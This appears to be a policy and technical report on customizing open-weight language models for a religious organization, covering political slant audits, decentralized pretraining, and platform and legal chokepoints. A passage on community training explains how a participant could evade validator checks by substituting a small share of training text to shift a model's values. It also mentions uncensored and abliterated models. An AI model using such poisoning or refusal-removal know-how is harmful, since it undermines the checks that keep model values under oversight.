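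Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Raschka's method of counting days can illustrate what that could mean, assuming that every new Kimi starts 64 days behind the closed frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and that the lag then grows by a day each day until the next one arrives.

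| Time between releases | Average lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 155 days | 247 days |
| 12 months | 247 days | 429 days |

If Kimi models were released yearly, they would on average be further behind than Ergo, which is now 177 days behind. This calculation is crude because other developers would fill some of the gaps, and a company with less computing power would probably start further behind. Still, chip policy alone could end the Chinese lead among open models.

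How short of computing power Chinese companies become depends on how strictly export controls are enforced. Rhodium estimates that firm controls would raise the American advantage in computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, while a more transactional policy would let it shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. It thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most likely. A shortage might also make Chinese companies more eager to publish weights, if Webster is right that they do so partly because they can't serve everyone themselves.

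Limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could also affect Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of distilling their models. If American companies manage to block this, Chinese developers will lose a cheap source of good examples. Nobody outside those companies knows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation, so the effect on future releases is hard to estimate.

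Relying on American models also carries political risks. Chan reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from some of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction. A diocese in Poland or Kenya might reasonably feel safer with a Chinese model on its own computers than with an American account that the US government can close.

### Which values come with the weights

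Using dilemmas from Reddit, Huang, Qin and colleagues found that where a model comes from makes surprisingly little difference to how it answers ordinary moral questions. Distillation may be part of the reason, because a model trained on another assistant's answers tends to pick up its opinions. If this guess is right, a successful crackdown on distillation could make Chinese models more distinctive. For now, the diocese would get much the same secular deathbed advice from either country's models.

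A model's Chinese origin shows mainly in how it handles politics. Webster says Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights". The audits of DeepSeek-R1, including Perplexity's and *R1dacted*, measured this mostly by counting refusals and stock replies.

Newer models need a different kind of audit, because some of them hardly refuse at all. Frank saw political refusals disappear in one model family while the slant grew, and counting refusals would have made this look like a complete success. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* came closer to measuring the slant by scoring the position each answer took.

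Slant is harder to find than refusal. A short script can catch "I can't discuss that", but only someone who knows the subject will notice a missing fact. For example, a Catholic parish might ask a model how free Catholics are in China. A good answer would mention that the state expects clergy to register, that some Catholics worship in unregistered communities, that the Vatican and Beijing have an agreement on appointing bishops, and that some prominent Catholics oppose it. A model could mislead a parishioner without saying anything false, by describing the agreement favorably and leaving out the unregistered communities.

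The diocese's planned tests would probably miss this. Most of the 500 cases would concern grief, marriage, money and the sacraments, with perhaps a handful about China. The diocese's training wouldn't fix the problem either, because its 40,000 examples of good pastoral counsel contain almost nothing about Chinese church politics.

A better test would use matched questions. The diocese could ask about restrictions on the Church in China and in another country with similar restrictions, and have a historian list the facts each answer should contain. Suppose the model gives five of six expected facts for the other country and two of six for China. One such result might be chance, but the same gap across 30 pairs would be hard to attribute to chance. Asking in several languages would also help, given how much R1's behaviour changed between English and Farsi.

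American models should be tested the same way. The NVIDIA model in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* answered questions about Taiwan differently in simplified Chinese, used on the mainland, than in traditional Chinese, used in Taiwan. This is probably because a model absorbs some of each side's views from its training text, whoever trains it. An American model may also treat American political assumptions as common sense, which American testers would find hard to notice if they share those assumptions.

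How much this matters depends on the customizer. For a parish assistant, a slanted paragraph about Taiwan is a minor fault that a short instruction can mostly correct. For a newspaper, a school history course or a Catholic charity that works in Hong Kong, the same slant could be a good reason to start from another model.

### The alternatives outside China

The main American models now cover most of the sizes a customizer might want. France's Mistral also publishes large models, but they appear in only 0.8% of the research papers that use a single model family. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) doesn't include Reflection AI, an American startup that set out to build open frontier models, in its list of developers that released large original American models in the first seven months of 2026.

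| Model | Parameters | For someone changing its values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 20 and 120 billion | Unrestricted licence, but no base checkpoint, and dates from August 2025 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 561 billion | NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron 3 training code and as much of the data as it may share |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 594 billion, 17 billion active | Cheap to train; the use policy doesn't ban changes of outlook |
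| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 816 billion, 42 billion active | Comes with software for fine-tuning and RL |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 952 billion | Same use policy as Inkling 2 Small |

Amazon's Ergo is stronger than any of these. At the start of 2026, Interconnects wrote that the success of gpt-oss showed the United States might again have the smartest open models within the year. That hasn't quite happened, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads, but the forecast looks much more accurate in December than it did in July.

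Inkling 2 Small is probably the most interesting of these for the diocese. Training it on Tinker costs about a twentieth as much as training Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it still needs a large server to run. Gemma is the obvious model to consider if the diocese wants one that fits on a single graphics card, and Olmo is better if the diocese wants to see the training data.

These alternatives are also less secure than they look. Meta has reversed its position on open weights twice this year, and most of the others come from companies that have made only one or two large releases. Alibaba faces political uncertainty, but it has published more than 460 Qwen models. To protect themselves from both government action and changes in corporate strategy, customizers should keep their examples and tests in a form that works with any model, and run them on one Chinese and one American candidate at each upgrade.

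## Could communities pretrain models of their own?

Communities can already pretrain language models over the internet, but the best result so far is only about as good as Meta's large open model from 2023. A diocese that joined such a project would also have little control over the model's values, because the organizers of the recent runs chose the training text and participants mainly supplied computing power. The main reason to join is insurance in case companies stop releasing capable weights. A base model that nobody could withhold would then be much more valuable than it is today.

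### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In a data centre, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, and each group calculates its own gradient. The groups then exchange their gradients, average them, and all take the same training step. They have to finish this exchange before the next step can begin.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a 72-billion-parameter model that scattered groups trained over the internet. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient takes up 144 gigabytes (GB). Uploading that over a 100-megabit connection would take

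$$\frac{144 \times 10^9 \times 8}{100 \times 10^6} = 11{,}520 \text{ seconds}$$

or 3.2 hours. With batches of the size they used, the run needs about 140,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take 51 years.

Unreliable computers are another problem. Volunteers can switch off their machines whenever they like, and in ordinary training one missing chip holds up all the others.

### Training apart and merging the changes

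Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method behind most internet training. It lets each site work alone for long periods:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, $\theta_t$.
2. Each site trains its own copy for $H$ steps on its own share of the text.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result for site $m$ is its change, $\Delta_m$.
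4. The sites share these changes, and an outer update combines them into new weights for everyone.

With $M$ sites, the simplest outer update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \, \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \Delta_m$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three sites train it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The changes are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, with an average of 0.06. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new shared weight is 0.94. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries some of the previous rounds' direction into the next update.

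Douillard and colleagues found that eight sites training this way did as well as sites that exchanged gradients at every step, while communicating 500 times less. But the method gets less efficient as more sites join. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses measurements from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a data centre to produce the same model.

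Compression reduces the traffic further. Covenant-72B's sites divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 65,536. The sites saved the unsent changes and added most of them to the next round's. The table shows how much this helps a site with a 100-megabit connection.

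| Exchange | Size of each upload | Number of uploads | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 144 GB | 140,000 | 51 years |
| Every 30 steps, uncompressed | 144 GB | 4,700 | 1.7 years |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 4,700 | 9 days |

Each site also has to download the other sites' changes, about 37 GB per round with 20 sites. Lidin and colleagues report an average pause of only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. Downloading 37 GB should take ten minutes at the limit they give, 500 megabits per second, so the real connections were probably faster. But even with a ten-minute pause, the chips would be busy two-thirds of the time.

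Slow connections are therefore no longer the main obstacle for a group that owns powerful hardware, but most people don't own any. Every site in this method has to hold and train a complete copy of the model, so a parish couldn't take part with its office computer. Training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.15 terabytes of memory at 16 bytes per parameter. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost about $350,000 a year at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier.

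### Splitting one model across smaller computers

Another approach gives each computer only part of the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters. They divided the model's layers into seven stages and copied each stage onto many computers. A coordinating program sent each piece of text through one computer per stage, then sent the corrections back along the same route.

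Sending the data for one piece of text between two stages would normally take over three seconds on a 200-megabit connection. The researchers designed the model so that this data could be 100 times smaller. Copies of the same stage also averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps, which kept them from drifting too far apart.

The run lasted 40 days, from May to June 2026, and used 330 outside computers. Computers joined and left constantly, but training never had to stop. For each unit of available computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have.

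Participants needed only one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection, much less than Covenant-72B required. But half the computers had at least 504 GB of ordinary memory, so many were probably professional machines rather than home PCs. Demand also exceeded the roughly 60 places available to outside computers at a time, and two-thirds of the internet addresses that tried to join never got in.

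*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) tries a third way to save memory. Each site trains only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and the sites periodically exchange these experts. The tested models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the paper doesn't show that the method works at the size of a leading open model.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered computers better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating attempts. Participants can generate them with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 computers this way, according to Epoch AI. A group of dioceses could share the work of using reinforcement learning to train a model in Catholic counsel. But INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, so this kind of project still needs someone else to release a good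 model.

### How good are the resulting models?

The table lists the main training runs done over the internet and two models trained in data centres. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The scores come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Compute (operations) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
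| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | $6.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 sites at a time on average, at least 70 in total | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 outside computers, plus the company's | $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ | – |
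| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One data centre | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One developer | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B is the first of these internet runs to match a conventional model of similar size. It used less computation than Llama 2 70B, though it scored lower on some tests of common sense. Consilience, which Nous Research trained on its Psyche network, did no better than guessing on MMLU despite using nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. The Covenant team ran all these tests, including the ones on rival models.

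Better data probably explains part of Covenant-72B's lead. Its organizers ended pretraining with a selected mixture that included instructions, mathematics and code, which improved its scores on harder tasks. The benchmark results therefore don't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

Avraham and colleagues did try to isolate the effect of training over the internet. They compared Pluralis-8B's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicted text, with that of a data-centre run that used the same compressed design. The internet run was only slightly worse over the period they compared. This is good evidence that the network worked, but it is little help in judging whether anyone would want to use the model.

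Matching Llama 2 is a modest achievement by current standards. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Its chat version was trained only on examples without long reasoning, so parishioners would probably prefer the stronger assistants they already use.

Training Covenant-72B took an estimated 260,000 chip-hours, based on the length of its training rounds, which would cost $1.3 million at $5 per chip-hour. The diocese could repeat its planned fine-tuning of Kimi K3.1 Pro about 40 times for that money, including the cost of the examples and tests.

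### The compute gap

The next table compares Covenant-72B with larger runs, using Epoch AI's estimates for the last three models.

| Model | Compute (operations) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 12 |
| GPT-5 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 140 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those for the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap to leading open-weight models is much smaller, and it matters more to the diocese because the diocese would be choosing between a community's model and a company's open-weight one.

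Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because internet projects would struggle to gather enough computing power.

It uses two earlier networks to estimate how large a project could become. At its peak, Folding@home, whose volunteers simulate proteins, could have performed about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 100 days. That is over 40 times Covenant-72B's total and more than three times Kimi K2.5's. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about $3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. But Bitcoin pays people to take part, so an AI project of that size would presumably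 also have to pay participants with something valuable.

Growth in 2026 looks much slower than Epoch AI's trend. A twentyfold increase over Consilience's compute would be nearly $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that. No larger internet pretraining run seems to have finished since Covenant-72B. One very large run could change this, but the diocese shouldn't plan on a community model catching up with Kimi.

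Large companies can also use these methods. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a developer could spread one very large training run across a dozen sites, although it expects companies to build larger data centres first. Reducing the communication needed between sites could therefore help leading developers advance as well as help communities catch up.

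Community training has the advantage that a run spread across many countries would be harder for a government to stop than one in a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can easily find large data centres, and that only a few organizations own them. If a government banned strong open-weight models, communities could still try to train their own, but at their current scale these would be far weaker than the models the ban covered.

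### Who decides what the model learns?

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, let anyone with suitable hardware join the training run, but its team chose the training text. About 99% of it was web text. The mixture used at the end of training was 27% instructions and 20% synthetic web text, so even a model trained from scratch can pick up habits from other developers' models.

Participants couldn't secretly add their own material either, at least not in large amounts. A validator program measured how much each site's proposed change improved the model's predictions on small samples of the text assigned to that site and of other text. If the change helped more with the other text, the site got a negative score. This test was meant to catch sites that copied someone else's work, but the diocese would probably have failed it too if it had trained on theology instead of its assigned web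 pages.

A small substitution might go undetected. If 20 sites contributed equally, one site that replaced a fifth of its text would control 1% of the total. Tice and colleagues greatly changed how often a small model chose misaligned answers by adding about that much synthetic text. Prediction tests on ordinary web pages might not reveal such a change. A community would therefore need to test the finished model's values even if every contribution had passed its checks.

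Pluralis Research kept closer control of its run. It checked that participants were running unmodified software, assigned each computer to a stage, and kept the first and last stages on its own machines. Those two stages had 30% of the network's computing power. Only the company's machines averaged the weights, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

Their long-term plan could be worse for customization. They want to prevent any participant from ever extracting the complete weights, so that the network can keep the model's commercial value and reward its contributors. That might fund larger models, but the diocese would still have to rent a model it had helped to build.

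### When the network depends on a cryptocurrency

Covenant-72B's participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes three Covenant platforms on Bittensor, for pretraining, reinforcement learning and renting computing power. This left the company heavily dependent on one network.

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, about a month after publishing its results. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network that was supposed to have no single controller. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended rewards to Covenant's projects and sold TAO to pressure the company. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* notes that losing the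 rewards would have left the team with no income.

Steeves denied that he could suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Either way, the project lost its network within weeks of its greatest success, and TAO fell 15% in two hours. If a diocese relied on such a network, a quarrel or a fall in the price of a cryptocurrency could end its project.

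Steeves then rebuilt Covenant's part of the network as Teutonic and set a goal of training a model with 1 trillion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live*. Teutonic's progress is harder to judge, because nobody has independently reproduced the benchmark results of an early release, as its model card, *Teutonic-I*, acknowledges. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a successor with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active, but its weights were still random, so all the pretraining remained to be done.

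### Universities, states and consortia

The largest recent community-minded training run, by Marin, used an ordinary data-centre design. Marin began at Stanford University and is now part of Open Athena, a nonprofit. In August 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on about 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the total computation at $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations, nearly six times Covenant-72B's. The run used 11 of Nvidia's large GB200 systems, with 72 GPUs each. Using them for three months would cost roughly $8.6 million at the assumed $5 per chip-hour.

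Marin has only ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). It could afford the run because the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing power, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. The donation supported a larger open model than any volunteer network has trained, but Marin may not be able to repeat a run that depended on a gift.

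Marin publishes its code, data mixture, decisions and failed experiments as it works. The diocese could look at the mixture and object to a choice before the model was finished, though Marin's staff would still make the decision. This would give the diocese a better chance to influence the model than supplying chips to Covenant-72B would have.

Public computing power can also support very large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how the Italian company Domyn pretrained a model with about 1 trillion parameters on shared European machines. But funding the machines doesn't give taxpayers a say in the model's values. Switzerland's Apertus went further, with a written charter, but its emphasis on neutrality and consensus might not suit a diocese that wants a model to defend Catholic teaching.

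The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* comes closest to shared control. The alliance, a nonprofit coalition, wants institutions in different countries to train one base model together while keeping sensitive data on their own computers. They would exchange only weights, have some influence over governance, and be free to make versions they fully own. BharatGen, an Indian company, has committed to anchor the project.

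Tapestry is still small. By September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving their data. Faster sites finished before they could learn much from slower ones. Halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse, a much larger loss than Douillard and colleagues found. Tapestry plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027 if it can find enough computing power, data and money.

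Tapestry's most relevant result for the diocese is that additional pretraining on culturally grounded text changed a model's answers to surveys about values but didn't significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. The partners in a shared base model would also disagree about religion and politics, so each would probably still have to fine-tune the model to add its own outlook.

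## Who can stop modified models from being distributed?

Once a few people have copies of a small modified model, nobody can reliably stop them from sharing it. But a handful of companies could keep a large one from most of its users, because few people can store or run it themselves. So far, hosts and payment firms have mainly used this power against sexual images and, occasionally, hacking tools. There is no documented case from 2026 of a company removing a language model because of its political, religious or moral outlook.

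### From the diocese to a parishioner

Suppose the diocese has trained its model and uploads the weights to a hub such as Hugging Face and the assistant's software to a code host such as GitHub. An inference provider, a company that runs models for others, hosts the model on chips rented from a cloud company. Parishioners use it through an app, and parishes pay for a subscription by card. Each company involved can interrupt the model's distribution.

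| Company | What it can do | What the diocese could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Remove the files, close the account or make the model harder to find | Use another hub or its own website |
| Code host | Remove the software | Publish the code on its own website |
| Inference provider | Refuse to run the model, or filter its answers | Find another provider or rent chips directly |
| Cloud firm | Cut off the servers | Rent elsewhere or buy a server |
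| App store | Reject or remove the app | Offer the assistant as a website |
| Payment company | Stop card payments | Take bank transfers or donations |

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that when a platform offers another company's model, both companies' rules apply to each answer. If the diocese runs a model on its own machine, the platform's rules don't apply, and nobody else can monitor the model.

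Few of the published rules concern a model's outlook. GitHub bans AI projects that promote child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. It judges a project partly by how its makers configure and market it.

App stores have gone further. Apple's guidelines have long barred "inflammatory religious commentary", and in 2010 the company removed an app for the Manhattan Declaration, a Christian statement against abortion and same-sex marriage, after complaints that it was offensive. The app didn't use AI, but its removal is an uncomfortable precedent for the diocese. Cloud firms rarely intervene over content, though Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, in January 2021 because of violent posts.

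An inference provider may drop a model simply because too few people use it. Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 has had no provider on OpenRouter for a year, and lack of demand seems a likelier reason than disapproval. Providers do appear when there is demand. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the commercial service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and sells access to other uncensored models. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes a start-up that makes money from models with their refusals removed.

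The original developer also has some control through its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that developers' documentation, use policies and licences are too weak to govern what others do with a model, but a developer could still make a copyright complaint. If Meta thought a Polish diocese had broken the Llama 4 licence, for example, it could send Hugging Face a takedown notice. The diocese could file a counter-notice, and Meta would then have 14 business days to take legal action, according to ConductAtlas' record of the hub's terms, *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026).

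### Why larger models strengthen these controls

Anyone can share a small model, but the largest ones are burdensome to distribute, even for people who want to help. The table assumes a 100-megabit connection and a price of 5 cents per gigabyte sent.

| File | Size | Time to upload once | Cost of 1,000 downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model | 0.3 GB | 26 seconds | $16 |
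| Adapter for Kimi K3 | 7 GB | 9 minutes | $350 |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 14 GB | 19 minutes | $700 |
| Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 31 hours | $70,000 |

A hub that hosts K3 derivatives for free therefore gives their makers something valuable. It could withdraw that support by limiting storage or charging for it, without discussing the models' content.

Running the model is harder than distributing it. Few parishes could pay $350,000 a year for a server, so nearly everyone who used a K3 derivative would depend on a hosting provider. If a few providers refused to run it, that could end its use even if the files still existed.

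People who uncensor models mostly avoid this problem by choosing small ones. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. But Hugging Face, the main hub, currently allows large derivatives too, including an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face is the most important of these companies for anyone who wants strangers to find a model. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers create harmful models, but distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how accessible those models are. The same applies to a model customized to reflect Catholic teaching, which will have few users if it is hard to find.

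Hugging Face may soon have a new owner, as Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.9 billion. Jensen Huang (2026) promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the hub would support open models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's chips. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

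Hugging Face's content policy, which dates from April 2025, bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. Uploaders must also take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to produce child abuse or pro-terror material. According to ConductAtlas, the policy also restricts discrimination, hate speech and harassment, and this restriction is the most likely to affect the diocese. If its model told a gay parishioner that the Church couldn't marry him, someone might report the model as discriminatory, and Hugging Face would have to decide whether a statement of doctrine broke the rule.

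The company relies heavily on user reports, according to *Monet* (2026), a study of image models made for harmful services. An organized group could therefore draw the staff's attention to a model they would never have examined otherwise.

Hugging Face can respond by removing the model, disabling access or suspending the account. ConductAtlas also lists a milder sanction, "unranking" the model. An uploader can complain to the company's legal team or go to a certified dispute settlement body. But the company can moderate further kinds of content under its policy as machine learning changes, and anyone who keeps using the site for ten days after a rule change has accepted it. The diocese therefore can't count on today's rules staying the same throughout a project that will last several years.

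Hugging Face has been lenient with uncensored models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. Its content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model's lack of refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for either purpose.

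In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same creator stayed up, with conditions that users must accept before downloading it, as did models that other creators promoted for hacking. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated them differently. The name may have mattered more than the weights. If so, the diocese would do well to describe its model plainly and avoid provocative language.

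An account called Triangle104 has also disappeared from Hugging Face, and it isn't clear whether the company or the owner removed it. It had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, or 11% of those that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted. Triangle104 and two other accounts had made 52% of the copies, so closing all three could have removed about half of them from Hugging Face, but other people keep copies on other sites. Ollama, a popular tool and registry for running models at home, appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications the study found, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%. A group could make its small model more likely to last by putting it on both.

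The closest political case is older and didn't involve language models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing. A Hugging Face co-founder said that making such models for "political purposes" violated the terms of a separate piece of software, and that impersonation without consent violated Hugging Face's own terms. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time. The company left up similar models of Joe Biden, and this inconsistency suggests that political sensitivity influenced at least one of the decisions.

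The lack of similar cases in 2026 is encouraging for the diocese, but it is only modest evidence that hubs tolerate such models. A hub could remove a little-known model or drop it from its rankings without any journalist noticing, and a Catholic diocese would attract far more attention and legal help than a small political sect.

### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, shows what payment companies can do. Many of its users made pornography, some of it depicting real people without their consent.

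Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes in 2025, and made content showing real people harder to find and impossible to earn money from (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that card payments still stopped on 23 May, so users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships. Civitai told them that the processors had "ultimately decided Civitai was still outside their comfort zone". It kept the new rules because specialist payment firms wouldn't begin talks without them.

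That same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people. It blamed payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

The ban did more to move the models to other sites than to make them unavailable. Users organized on Discord, a chat service, to save them before the deadline, then uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face (404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*). *Monet* later found that about 12% of the harmful models on CivArchive, an archive with no published takedown procedure, had been banned from their original platforms.

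Civitai regained card payments in October 2025 by making Civitai Green, which excludes sexual content, a separate platform with its own currency and ordinary payment options (Civitai, 2025). The main site continued to allow sexual images.

The diocese is in a stronger position than Civitai was. It can give its model away, and if it shares a server with a few dozen other organizations, they can pay for it by bank transfer. A company selling a politically unpopular assistant to thousands of individual subscribers would be much more vulnerable to pressure from payment firms. These firms have so far concentrated on sexual content, including in video games, as 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* describes. But Civitai had little power to appeal, and a company with controversial moral views might have just as little.

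### Legal duties of people who modify models

European law puts few duties on an ordinary customizer. Under the European Commission's limit, a customizer would count as a model's provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the customizer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other general-purpose models.

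The table compares these limits with the diocese's planned run of 100 million tokens. It assumes that Kimi K3 took $10^{25}$ operations and that the diocese can't estimate the figure for Qwen3.8-27B. The costs use Tinker's November prices.

| Model | Limit (operations) | Diocese's run (operations) | Cost of training up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $6 \times 10^{19}$ | About $170 million |
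| Qwen3.8-27B | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | About $840,000 |

Even the stricter limit is about 2,000 times the size of the planned run. Anyone who exceeded it would have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The diocese would still have to tell parishioners that they were talking to a machine, because the AI Act requires this of anyone who offers a chatbot to the public.

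### Laws on illegal content

Other laws depend on what the model produces. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing manipulated sexual images of people without their consent (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make such images or lack reasonable safeguards against making them. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December.

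Hugging Face is an obvious target for efforts to stop modified models from being distributed. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined the code of popular image and video generation demos on the site and found that only 3% checked their output. Seven of the nine image-editing models they tested undressed a person in a photograph on request. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) notes that the findings led to scrutiny from regulators in the EU and the UK. If Hugging Face responds with stricter automatic moderation, it could also catch harmless models.

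Speech laws matter more to people who change a model's values. In the EU, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up, so a credible complaint pressures the host to act quickly. Germany prohibits Holocaust denial and incitement to hatred, and a service that produced either would be in serious legal trouble. It's less clear whether a file of weights is illegal if it could produce such text but hasn't been used to.

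Expressing ordinary Catholic teaching on marriage and euthanasia is legal across the EU. A model that expresses liberal views on homosexuality would be harder to distribute in Russia, which bans what it calls LGBT propaganda. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A host might block a model in one country and keep it available elsewhere.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether US law treats weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. Those protections would restrict the government but wouldn't oblige Hugging Face or Apple to carry a model.

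### Export controls on hosts

Export controls are a poor way to recall weights that people have already downloaded. American rules issued in January 2025 excluded open-weight models from their controls on model exports, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. In May 2025, the government decided not to enforce the rules.

Controls on hosts could have more effect. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only "at the right chokepoints".

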